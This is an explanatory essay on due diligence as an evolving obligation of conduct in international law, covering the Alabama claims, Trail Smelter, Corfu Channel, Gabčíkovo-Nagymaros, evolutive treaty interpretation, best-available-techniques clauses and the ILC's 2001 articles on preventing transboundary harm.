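# Due diligence as an evolving obligation of conduct in international law

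## What due diligence and obligations of conduct mean in international law

In international law, due diligence is the standard of care by which courts judge whether a state has tried hard enough to prevent harm. It applies to obligations of conduct, which require a state to make a certain effort towards a goal but not to guarantee the result. For example, a state that licenses, inspects and prosecutes as it should has met its obligation even if a factory on its territory still pollutes a neighbouring state's river. It would breach the obligation if it had been warned of the danger and did nothing.

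States and arbitrators developed the idea of due diligence in the nineteenth century, in disputes over wartime neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property, as Ridings recounts in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), a proposal for a United Nations study of the subject. Courts have since applied it to embassies, rivers and armed groups, and Ridings considers it relevant to outer space, global health and the development of artificial intelligence. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much diligence is "due". That depends on the danger, what the state knew and what it had the means to do, all of which can change without any change to the rule's wording.

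### Who makes the rules and who applies them

States, rather than a legislature, make international law, mainly through treaties and custom. Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that lawyers identify from a general practice that states accept as law. Habit alone does not create custom. Governments send each other condolences, for example, but do not think the law requires it.

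Three kinds of court matter here. The International Court of Justice in The Hague is the principal court of the United Nations and decides disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg deals mainly with the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Arbitral tribunals are temporary panels that two states appoint to decide a single dispute.

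A judgment binds only the states that were parties to the case, and only for that case. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body, such as the UN General Assembly. It has no parties and does not bind as a judgment does. The difference matters less for states that were not parties to the judgment, because neither document formally binds them and both set out the judges' considered view of the law.

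The International Law Commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts who draft statements of the law. Its drafts do not bind states by themselves, but courts rely on them heavily. In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic, with Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports. That work is unfinished, and lawyers still disagree on whether due diligence is itself an obligation or only a measure of how a state performs one.

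### Effort and outcome

Everyday contracts show the difference between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A doctor who takes on a patient has an obligation of conduct, which is to treat the patient competently. If the patient dies despite competent treatment, the doctor has not breached that obligation. A carrier who takes on a parcel has an obligation of result, which is to deliver it, and breaches that obligation if the parcel does not arrive, however carefully the driver drove. Much of the practical difference lies in proof, because the patient has to show what the doctor did wrong, while the customer only has to show that the parcel did not arrive.

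French civil lawyers gave the distinction its modern form. René Demogue set it out in a treatise of the 1920s, using the terms *obligation de moyens* (of means) and *obligation de résultat* (of result). In 1936 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied the same reasoning to the case of a patient injured by X-ray treatment. It held that the doctor had promised attentive care consistent with established scientific findings, not a cure. Because those findings change, a treatment that satisfied the contract in 1936 could breach an identically worded contract twenty years later.

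The distinction reached the International Law Commission in an altered form. In the late 1970s the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, then the Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, proposed separate draft articles on breach of an obligation to adopt a particular course of conduct (article 20), to achieve a specified result (article 21) and to prevent a given event (article 23). Ago sorted duties by how far international law dictates the means. He treated a treaty duty to pass a particular statute as an obligation of conduct, because the treaty fixes the step to take, and a duty to reach some state of affairs by any means the state chooses as an obligation of result. A French lawyer would tend to treat the duty to pass the statute as one of result, because sincere effort cannot replace passing it, and a duty to protect embassies by means of the state's choosing as one of conduct,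 because it may require only proper care. Obligations of conduct were therefore stricter than obligations of result in Ago's scheme but more lenient in French law.

James Crawford, the Australian jurist who completed the project as its last rapporteur, urged great caution about the scheme in 1999. It clashed with civil-law usage, and its labels added little. The International Law Commission was writing rules on the consequences of breach, but whether a state has breached a duty depends on the primary rule, which sets out what the state must do or not do. A lawyer has to interpret that rule before classifying the duty as one of conduct or of result, so the classification cannot replace the interpretation. In the Commission's debate on the articles, Bruno Simma, a German member, asked colleagues to recognise that the distinction had become almost commonplace among scholars and between states.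 The Commission still left Ago's classification out of the articles on state responsibility that it adopted in 2001.

The Commission also left due diligence out of its 2001 articles. Ridings writes that the Commission treated it as part of the primary rules and as varying with context. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, calls this the conventional understanding, but points out that during the drafting the Commission had treated due diligence as a possible part of the secondary rules, which govern the consequences of breach. Although the 2001 articles did not codify the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result, courts continued to use it, in the French sense.

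The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is less clear than the examples of the doctor and the carrier suggest. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, addressed what Ridings had called a paradox, that due diligence seems to aim at a result yet operates as a standard of conduct. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, thinks the paradox is resolved because, once the primary rule establishes what diligence requires, performing that conduct becomes the relevant result. This reasoning works for a fixed step such as notifying a neighbour, which a state has either taken or not. It works less well for a duty to take "all appropriate measures", because nobody can list in advance the steps that would fulfil the duty, and judges have to assess the effort itself.

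### Answering for private conduct

Much of the harm in the cases comes from private actors, such as shipbuilders, a mining company or a crowd of militants. A state is not responsible for their conduct merely because they operate on its territory. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. That conduct is chiefly the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries, police and courts, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private company's release of fumes is therefore not ordinarily an act of the state.

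However, a wrongful act can consist of an omission, as the International Law Commission confirmed in its commentary. If the state had a duty to control the company but never inspected it, the state is responsible for its own failure to inspect. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) accordingly treats responsibility for negligence separately from responsibility for private conduct that is attributed to the state.

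The Tehran hostages case shows two ways a state can become responsible in connection with private acts. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' seizure of the United States embassy in 1979 as Iran's act. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, because the authorities knew of the danger and had the means to act but did nothing. But it treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own conduct once Iran's leaders had publicly approved it and decided to prolong it.

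The term "due diligence" is also used for companies, which causes confusion. In business it means the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a firm. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, it means the process by which a company identifies and deals with the harm that its operations and suppliers may do to people. Where the law requires this process, the requirement usually comes from national or European Union legislation. State due diligence, by contrast, is a standard for judging how a government performs its own international duty. A government may require companies to carry out human rights checks as its way of meeting that duty. If a company then fails to do so, the state is not automatically in breach, though it may be if nobody enforces the requirement. Oyarzábal doubts that anyone can draw a firm methodological line between state and non-state due diligence,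 because states may bear responsibility in connection with private conduct that is not attributable to them.

### Four early cases

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, and its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade building and outfitting foreign warships. Confederate agents got around the wording of the Act and obtained cruisers from Liverpool. HISTORY.com's *Alabama claims* (2009) reports that the cruisers destroyed or captured more than 250 American merchant ships and drove 700 more to foreign flags. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments sent the American claims to five arbitrators and agreed on three rules for them to apply, two of which required a neutral government to use "due diligence". Britain accepted the rules for the arbitration but denied that they had been the law when the ships sailed, which weakens the award as evidence of customary law in the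 1860s.

The award is influential because the arbitrators measured diligence by risk. In the text that The London Gazette printed on 16 September 1872, they said a neutral must take care in "exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the warring sides. American diplomats had warned London while the *Alabama* was under construction, but the order to detain it came too late to carry out. Britain argued that its legislation gave it too little power to act, and the arbitrators rejected that excuse. A Nassau court's acquittal of another cruiser, the *Florida*, did not help Britain either.

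The arbitrators did not hold Britain responsible for every raider, though, and unanimously cleared it over five other cruisers. They found no failure of diligence when the *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel and became a warship near Madeira, but three of the five found Britain negligent from the time the ship secretly enlisted men in Melbourne. If Britain had been obliged to guarantee an outcome, the arbitrators would have had no reason to divide the voyage. The indemnity was 15.5 million dollars in gold.

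The *Alabama* rules concerned neutrality in war. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)* case gave due diligence a broader basis. The United States and the Netherlands both claimed the small island, which lies between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The sole arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, ruled for the Netherlands in 1928. The American claim rested on Spanish discovery, but Huber preferred the state that had continuously and peacefully exercised authority there, partly because sovereignty carries a duty. He wrote that a state's exclusive right to act within its territory comes with an obligation to protect the rights of other states there, which an absent sovereign cannot do. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,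 credits the award with linking due diligence to reasonable care. That reading is generous, because Huber tied the duty to territory in a case about title and left open how much care it demands.

A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into the state of Washington, and Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1938 the tribunal awarded 78,000 dollars for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law. It turned to future harm in 1941. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they drew on US Supreme Court rulings in suits that American states had brought over air and water pollution. They concluded in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends injurious fumes into another state, at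 least where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it.

The tribunal's order reads more like an obligation of result than one of conduct. It required the smelter to refrain from causing any damage in Washington through fumes, and it did not depend on how careful the Canadian government had been. But the tribunal considered reasonable precaution throughout its reasoning. It drew on a Swiss case in which one canton complained about a shooting range near its border in another. The Swiss federal court let shooting resume after the neighbouring canton improved the range, though some risk remained, and held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. The arbitrators also wrote that science had recently made great progress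 in controlling fumes and that this progress should be taken into account. Their technical consultants had studied smoke and weather over three growing seasons, with power to direct how the smelter ran, and the tribunal allowed the permanent controls to be modified later. The award therefore already tied a polluter's obligations to what current techniques allowed.

The central dispute in the Corfu Channel case was whether Albania knew about mines in its waters, whereas nobody doubted that Britain knew of the *Alabama* or Canada of the smelter. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing forty-five sailors and officers. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The judges did not seriously consider the suggestion that Albania had laid them, since there were only a few launches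 and motor boats on its whole coast, and they found its alleged collusion with Yugoslavia unproven. They also refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in its waters.

The Court did allow Albania's knowledge of the minelaying to be inferred. A state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from obtaining direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, sets out two sets of facts that supported the inference. First, Albania had been guarding these waters closely, yet when it learned of the minefield it protested against the British fleet and never against the minelaying. Second, naval experts who visited the coast reported that the minelayers must have worked there for at least two hours, with the nearest mine 500 metres from shore, and that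 a normal lookout with binoculars would have noticed them. The Court held Albania responsible in 1949 by eleven votes to five.

Albania's breach was its failure to notify shipping and warn the approaching British ships, which a lookout had reported about two hours before the first explosion. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from a law institute at New York University, reproduces the Court's grounds: basic humanity, free communication by sea, and the rule that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights. Ridings notes that "knowingly" has no counterpart in the French text. A state that took care to remain ignorant might rely on that word to escape responsibility, while the French text gives judges more room to ask what the state should have found out. The Court had inferred that Albania had actual knowledge,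 so the difference did not affect the outcome.

### What a court has to settle

Before a court can find a state negligent, it has to identify the primary rule, because that rule determines what the state must try to achieve, whom the rule protects and how serious the harm must be. The threshold of serious injury by fumes in *Trail Smelter*, for example, would not help a court decide whether a state should have warned ships about a minefield. Oyarzábal criticizes judges and governments for often conflating the duty not to allow harmful activities, the narrower duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, and the standard of diligence that courts use to assess whether a state has complied.

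The next factor is what the state knew or should have known. Oyarzábal argues that diligence has long included the vigilance a good government would show in looking for risks, and that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know. The experts in the Corfu Channel case assumed coastguards with binoculars. A claim of ignorance would be harder to believe if the coast had radar.

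The court must also decide what the state could have done. UNIDIR describes this as power over the source of the risk. Besson separates control over the source from the capacity to adopt measures. The distinction matters because a government may have full authority over a site but no trained inspectors to send there. Albania needed only to send a warning. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected the plea of inadequate statutes, which a government can fix by legislating. None of the four cases depended on a state's lack of money or skill to act, so they leave open how far such a lack lowers the standard.

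## Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros and treaty clauses that absorb new standards

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to dam the Danube together. Both sides later broke the treaty, and knowledge of rivers and wetlands advanced. In 1997 the International Court of Justice had to decide what the treaty still required. Lawyers often cite its judgment to argue that a state's duty under a treaty can become more demanding while the wording stays the same.

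### The dispute over the dams

The treaty covered about 200 kilometres of river between Bratislava and Budapest. According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), the two governments wanted electricity, better navigation and flood protection, and agreed to share costs and benefits equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would send most of the water into a bypass canal on Czechoslovak territory, where a 720-megawatt power plant would stand at Gabčíkovo. The engineers planned to run it in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it twice a day when demand was highest. A second dam and a smaller plant at Nagymaros, further downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges.

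The parties put the technical details in a separate document, the Joint Contractual Plan, which they amended often. It reserved a minimum of 50 cubic metres of water per second for the old riverbed, and 200 in the growing season if needed. Three articles of the treaty itself dealt with the environment in very general terms. Article 15 obliged the parties to ensure, by the means specified in the plan, that the project did not impair water quality. Article 19 obliged them to protect nature by the same means, and Article 20 called for appropriate measures to protect fishing.

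Opposition to the project grew in Hungary during the 1980s. Critics feared that it would ruin the Szigetköz, a plain of river branches and wetlands, and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Hungarian government asked for slower work in 1983, but in February 1989 it signed a protocol to speed the work up. It then suspended construction at Nagymaros that May and abandoned it in October.

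That left Czechoslovakia with a nearly finished power plant and no water to run it. In November 1991 it began building its own dam upstream at Čunovo, where it held both banks, under a plan known as Variant C. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty six days later. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split on 1 January 1993, and that April it agreed with Hungary to take the case to the Court.

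### What the Court refused

Hungary's main defence was "ecological necessity". In the law of state responsibility, necessity excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had not established the peril. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that reliably forecasting the ecological effects would take at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. The judges held that fear of a possible peril is not enough, although a distant harm can count as imminent if it is certain to come. They added that Hungary had other options, such as tipping gravel into the river to replace what it eroded and treating river water for Budapest, even if these cost more. Hungary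 had also helped bring about the situation. Fourteen of the fifteen judges agreed that it had no right to stop work.

This is harsh on a government that halts a project because it does not know enough about the risks. But the test is strict because necessity is a defence for a state that has broken an obligation. A risk can be too uncertain to justify abandoning a treaty and still serious enough that a diligent government should investigate it.

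The Court also found against Czechoslovakia. It held by ten votes to five that Czechoslovakia had no right to put Variant C into operation, because doing so took control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water. By nine votes to six it held that building the works had been lawful, since Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned them if the two sides had reached an agreement.

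Hungary also argued, on five grounds, that it had validly ended the treaty. The Court rejected all five by eleven votes to four. Necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but cannot terminate it. Czechoslovakia's breach could not justify Hungary's May 1992 notice of termination either, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the Danube.

Articles 15, 19 and 20 supported Hungary's demand for modern environmental standards, but they weakened its other three grounds for leaving the treaty. Hungary argued that a joint investment compatible with environmental protection had become impossible, and the Court replied that these articles let the parties readjust the project by negotiation at any time. Hungary also relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, including advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen,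 and that the articles were designed to accommodate change and had allowed the parties to take account of them. Hungary's third argument was that new environmental law ruled out performance. Neither side claimed that a new peremptory norm (a rule that overrides any treaty) had emerged, and the Court held that the parties could bring new norms into the project through the same articles.

### How new standards entered the treaty

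According to paragraph 112 of the judgment, Articles 15, 19 and 20 set general aims without prescribing particular measures, and leave the parties to agree on the means in the Joint Contractual Plan. When the parties negotiate those means, they must take new environmental norms into consideration. They can do this by amending the plan, without amending the treaty.

In paragraph 140, the Court held that Articles 15 and 19 require the parties to consider current standards when they evaluate environmental risks, because the articles impose a "continuing -- and thus necessarily evolving -- obligation". It applied this requirement to activities begun in the past as well as to new ones. A duty to protect a river from the effects of a power plant lasts as long as the plant runs, whereas a duty to build a lock ends when the lock is complete. While the duty to protect the river lasts, a court can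 ask at any point whether the state is acting on the knowledge available at that time.

This duty was limited, however. The parties had to consider new norms and give new standards "proper weight", but the Court did not say that they had to comply with any particular standard, and it set no limit values. It ordered them to negotiate in good faith, look afresh at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant and find a satisfactory solution for the flow in the old riverbed. It left them to decide the volume of water. A temporary 1995 agreement had already set an average flow of 400 cubic metres per second, eight times the minimum in the original plan.

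The Court also told the parties to run the system jointly unless they agreed otherwise, and held that each owed the other compensation. It did not order Slovakia to demolish the works at Čunovo. Nor did it order Hungary to build Nagymaros, which had no purpose once both sides had given up peak-mode operation.

The Court wrote that the treaty contained obligations of conduct, of performance and of result, but did not say which articles belonged to which class. It asked the parties to assess risks, consider standards and negotiate, which are all forms of conduct, even though a duty to "ensure" that water quality is not impaired looks like an obligation of result. The judgment therefore helps explain due diligence, although the Court spoke of "vigilance and prevention" instead. The Court relied on the judgment again in its 2025 climate opinion.

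### Evolutive interpretation, step by step

Hungary had asked the Court to read the 1977 treaty in light of newer and stricter law. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation, which means reading a treaty term by its present meaning or present standards where the parties are taken to have intended that. The 1997 judgment did not explain the method in much detail, but the Court did so in 2009, in a case about tourist boats.

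Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of later agreements and practice between the parties and of other international rules that apply between them. Article 32 allows them to consult the drafting history, mainly to confirm a reading or resolve an obscurity. Neither article specifies whether the "ordinary meaning" is the meaning at signature or the meaning today.

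In the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights (Judgment)* (2009), Costa Rica and Nicaragua disagreed about an 1858 treaty that gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would exclude boats carrying tourists. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court applied the Vienna Convention's rules on treaty interpretation as customary law, although the treaty predated the convention by more than a century and Nicaragua had never joined the convention.

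The Court settled the meaning of "objetos" without relying on evolutionary interpretation. Nicaragua's translation made the rest of the sentence meaningless, and in 1887 both governments had submitted English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce". The word "comercio" was harder to interpret. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 it meant trade in goods and not services, and that only this original meaning reflected the drafters' intent.

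The Court agreed that the parties' common intention decides the matter, but held that they may have intended a word's meaning to change over time. It would presume this intention if the parties had used a generic term, meaning one for a whole class of things, that they must have known was likely to change in meaning, and had made the treaty for a very long or unlimited period. "Commerce" refers to a class of activity, and the treaty described the right of navigation as perpetual. The Court therefore applied the word's present meaning and held that Costa Rican boats could carry paying passengers, including tourists.

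The Court took the presumption from its 1978 judgment in the Aegean Sea case, where it had interpreted "territorial status" in a 1931 Greek document according to the law of the 1970s. It also acknowledged cases in which it had kept to the original meaning. In 1952, for example, it had interpreted "dispute" in an 1836 treaty on Morocco as the parties would have understood it in 1836.

A treaty term whose meaning evolves still has limits. Costa Rica argued that "commerce" covered almost any contact between people, including trips by police and other public officials. The Court rejected this reading because the words "for the purposes of commerce" would then have restricted nothing. But it inferred from the treaty as a whole that people living on the Costa Rican bank could use the river to reach schools and doctors.

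The case was a mild test of the method, because Nicaragua conceded that carrying passengers on the river was already profitable in 1858, and the Court only assumed for the sake of argument that the meaning of "commerce" had changed. The case matters because the judges stated the rule so openly. Eirik Bjorge's case note, *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), points out that lawyers had associated the method mainly with human rights treaties and that it had been less evident in general international law.

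Arbitrators had already applied the idea beyond generic terms. The Iron Rhine is a railway from Antwerp to Germany across Dutch territory. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *In the Arbitration Regarding the Iron Rhine (“Ijzeren Rijn”) Railway* (2005) traces Belgium's right of transit to the 1839 treaty that separated the two countries. That treaty let Belgium extend a road or canal through Dutch Limburg at its own expense. The railway opened in 1879, and through traffic stopped in 1991. When Belgium sought to reopen and modernise the line in 1998, parts of the route crossed land that the Netherlands had designated as nature reserves. The two governments disagreed over who should pay for measures such as tunnels and noise barriers.

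This time railway technology had changed, not the meaning of a generic word. The five arbitrators still preferred an evolutive reading because it would keep the treaty effective for its purpose. Belgium's right therefore extended to a modern railway, but Belgium also had to contribute to the environmental protection that such a railway now required. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Interpretation of the Award of the Arbitral Tribunal* confirms that the Netherlands had to restore the line to its condition before 1991, but that this duty did not cover the cost of significant upgrades.

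In the San Juan case, the question was whether a word had come to cover more activities. In the Danube case, "protection of nature" could mean the same thing in 1997 as in 1977, but people knew more about what threatened nature and how to protect it. In a separate opinion to the 1997 judgment, the Algerian judge Mohammed Bedjaoui wrote that the environment is still water, air, earth and vegetation, while the scientific explanation of damage and the technical means of limiting it have progressed. Due diligence changes in the same way, since a court can expect more of a government that has better instruments without giving "diligence" a new meaning.

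### The intertemporal rule and the fear of rewriting treaties

The main objection to evolving standards is that they may be unfair to states that followed the law as it stood. The intertemporal rule guards against this by requiring courts to judge conduct by the law in force when it took place. Max Huber gave the classic statement of the rule in the 1928 *Island of Palmas* award. The International Law Commission included the same idea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a state commits a breach only if the obligation bound it at the time of the act. Britain made a related point when it denied that the *Alabama* rules had been law when the cruisers sailed.

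Courts have not always given the intertemporal rule full effect when interpreting treaties. The headnote to the published text of the *Award in the Arbitration Regarding the Iron Rhine (“Ijzeren Rijn”) Railway* (2005) records a "restrictive use of intertemporal rule" and a preference for evolutive interpretation. Bedjaoui thought evolutive interpretation needed firm limits. He argued that interpretation should normally refer to the law at the time the treaty was made, because later law could not have influenced the parties' intentions. In his view, a state accepts specific obligations and cannot take on unknown ones. He considered that judges who substitute a different body of law for the one the parties had in mind are revising the treaty, which requires the parties' consent.

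He nevertheless reached the same result as the majority on Articles 15, 19 and 20. The parties had written "protection" without qualification, and he thought that respecting their choice meant reading such vague words by the standards of each period. He complained that the Court had not explained this carefully enough. Christopher Weeramantry, the Court's vice-president, went much further, arguing that if a project under a treaty of 1950 is still operating in 2000, the environmental standards of 2000 apply to it, whatever the treaty's wording.

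Bedjaoui's position is easier to reconcile with consent, but it depends on how judges identify the parties' intentions. There is little reason to believe that the negotiators of 1858 thought about whether the meaning of "commerce" would change. The Court presumed that they did, based on the type of word and the treaty's duration. The presumption is more convincing for the 1977 treaty, because the parties left the environmental measures to a plan they could amend.

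A moving standard can be consistent with the intertemporal rule. In the Island of Palmas arbitration, Huber distinguished the creation of a right from its continued existence. He judged Spain's discovery of the island by sixteenth-century law, but a claim to still own it in the twentieth century had to satisfy later law, which required the actual exercise of authority. The same reasoning applies to a continuing duty. Suppose a government licensed a factory in 1978 with the best filters then available, and much better ones came onto the market in 1990. A court cannot find the government negligent in 1978 for not requiring the 1990 filters, but it can ask why the factory was still using the old ones in 1997. The rule may have been "take all appropriate measures" since 1978, but the court would be applying it to conduct in 1997.

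That leaves the question of how quickly the owner should have replaced the filters, and at what cost. The only answer in the 1997 judgment is negotiation. Many treaties address the question in advance, through clauses whose requirements change as standards develop.

### Best available techniques

The OSPAR Convention, which protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, is an early and influential example. It opened for signature in Paris in September 1992 and entered into force in March 1998 (OSPAR, *Convention Text*, 1992). Under OSPAR's *Annex I On the Prevention and Elimination of Pollution from Land-Based Sources* (1992), states must require "best available techniques" for point sources, such as a factory's discharge pipe. For diffuse sources, such as run-off from farmland, they must require "best environmental practice", a suitable combination of control measures.

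OSPAR's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) & Best Environmental Practices (BEP)* quotes the definition in Appendix 1 of the convention. Best available techniques are "the latest stage of development (state of the art)" of processes, facilities or methods of operation that indicate the practical suitability of a measure for limiting discharges, emissions and waste. Because of the word "latest", the benchmark changes as techniques develop, but the requirement of "practical suitability" keeps it from getting too far ahead of industry, since a promising laboratory result would not qualify.

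The appendix then lists what regulators should consider when they apply the definition: comparable methods recently tried with success, advances in technology and science, the nature and volume of the discharges, whether a technique is economically feasible, and how long new and existing plants need to install it. The last two factors address the problem of the old filters, because the owner of an existing plant may get more time than the builder of a new one.

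The drafters also stated in the appendix that the best available technique for a given process "will change with time" in the light of technological advances, economic and social factors, and changes in scientific understanding. Because the list includes economic factors, the standard could in principle become less demanding, for example if a technique became much more expensive. But cost is only one consideration, and the appendix also requires states to take further measures if the best available techniques do not produce environmentally acceptable results.

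Later treaties also use the phrase "best available techniques", but with different limits. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived toxic chemicals, defines a technique as "available" if operators can obtain it and it exists on a scale that the industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions. The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury takes account of economic and technical considerations for a given country or even a given facility. Two states could therefore apply different techniques to similar power stations and both comply. This makes Minamata's benchmark more sensitive to a state's capacity, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant government to claim that it can't afford better techniques. The convention limits this somewhat by obliging states to require best available techniques for new sources in listed industries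 within five years of joining.

### Best available science

Other clauses refer to knowledge instead of technology. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal states to take into account "the best scientific evidence available" when they conserve fish stocks. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to base their measures for certain shared stocks on the best scientific evidence available, and does not let them postpone action because that evidence is inadequate. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, the parties aim to reduce greenhouse gas emissions rapidly after they peak globally, in accordance with "best available science".

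Such clauses give governments less specific instructions than a clause on techniques does. A regulator who knows the best available filter knows roughly what to require of a factory, but a fisheries minister who knows the size of a cod stock still has to choose a quota, and may weigh jobs against the risk of depletion. The word "available" is also a problem, because a state that never surveys its fish has little evidence available. The 1995 agreement reduces this problem by separately requiring states to collect and share data and to promote research.

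### Who updates each benchmark

The wording of a clause does not settle who decides that the standard has moved. The arrangements vary widely.

| Benchmark | Who updates it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Water quality and nature protection under the 1977 Danube treaty | Hungary and Slovakia | They agree on changes to the Joint Contractual Plan |
| Best available techniques under OSPAR | The OSPAR Commission, in which the parties sit | It adopts decisions and recommendations, often for one industry |
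| Best available techniques under the Stockholm Convention | The conference of the parties, with expert advice | It adopts and revises guidelines, which states should take into consideration, though the wording is not mandatory |
| Best available techniques under the Minamata Convention | The conference of the parties | It adopts and reviews guidance, which states must take into account |
| Best scientific evidence on fish stocks | Scientific bodies that advise governments and regional fisheries organisations | They issue new stock assessments and catch advice |
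| Best available science under the Paris Agreement | In practice, mainly the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Its scientists review published research in periodic reports |

OSPAR's system is among the most detailed. Its measures include a 1998 recommendation on best available techniques for zinc and other non-ferrous metal works. The commission also removes measures it no longer needs, and in 2024 it set aside a recommendation on mercury from dentistry (OSPAR, 2025). Its decisions bind the states that accept them, but its recommendations do not. Since the definition refers to the latest stage of development, a technique can become the best available before the commission has written anything about it. A court then needs other evidence of current practice. In a later dispute over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice used an industry reference document.

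The Paris Agreement does not name a body to decide what the best available science is. The Court filled that gap in its climate opinion. The headnotes in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describe the IPCC's reports as the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they cannot rewrite the underlying chapters.

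The Danube treaty had no outside body to update its standards, so updating them depended on two governments that were already in dispute. Their negotiations after the judgment did not produce a settlement, and in 1998 Slovakia asked the Court for an additional judgment on how to carry out the first one. Slovakia withdrew the request in 2017, before the Court had ruled on it.

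## The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm

The Danube judgment and the clauses on best available techniques concern states that had agreed on a treaty, but neighbouring states often have no treaty about a particular hazard. For such cases, the International Law Commission adopted 19 draft articles in 2001, separately from its articles on state responsibility of the same year. The Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describe what a state should do before it permits a dangerous activity, while the activity continues, and in an emergency. The Commission wrote in the commentary, not in the articles, that the standard of care can change.

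### What the articles are worth without a treaty

The rules on wrongful acts that the Commission was drafting in the 1970s did not suit activities such as nuclear power, because a state can run a reactor lawfully and carefully and still contaminate its neighbour. In 1978 the Commission therefore began a second project, on harm from lawful activities. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject from 1997, recounts the disputes that slowed the project, including whether the state or the operator should pay for damage. The Commission finished the rules on prevention first and covered payment in a set of principles that it adopted in 2006.

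The Commission recommended a convention based on the articles, but states have not concluded one. An article may still reflect customary law, but a lawyer has to show this article by article, because the Commission both codifies existing law and develops new law, and it did not say which articles do which. This is easy for the basic duty to prevent harm, which the International Court of Justice affirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but much harder for details such as fixed time limits.

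### The procedure for a state of origin

Suppose a company wants to build a pesticide plant on a river just upstream of a border. The state where the plant would stand, called the state of origin, must first decide whether Article 1 covers the project. The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place in the state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that risk causing significant harm in another state through their physical consequences. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Commission decided against listing hazardous activities in an annex, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date.

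If the plant is covered, Article 3 requires the government to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the neighbouring state or, if it cannot fully prevent that harm, to minimise the risk. Most of the other articles specify the steps this involves.

Under Article 6, the company needs the government's authorisation to build and to make major changes, such as adding a large new production line. Existing plants need it too, though the Commission accepted that their owners might need time to comply. If the company breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the government must respond, if necessary by withdrawing it.

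Article 7 requires the government to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the plant could do across the border. The company may carry out the assessment, but the Commission expected a public or private authority to evaluate it on the government's behalf. It also expected the government to accept responsibility for the conclusions. The Commission left the detailed contents of the assessment to national law. The International Court of Justice later recognised a customary duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment in such cases.

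If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the government to notify the neighbour, send it the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. Article 14 lets the government withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but it must still share as much as it can. Under Article 11, a neighbour that hears of the plant by other means can ask for notification if it documents reasonable grounds for concern.

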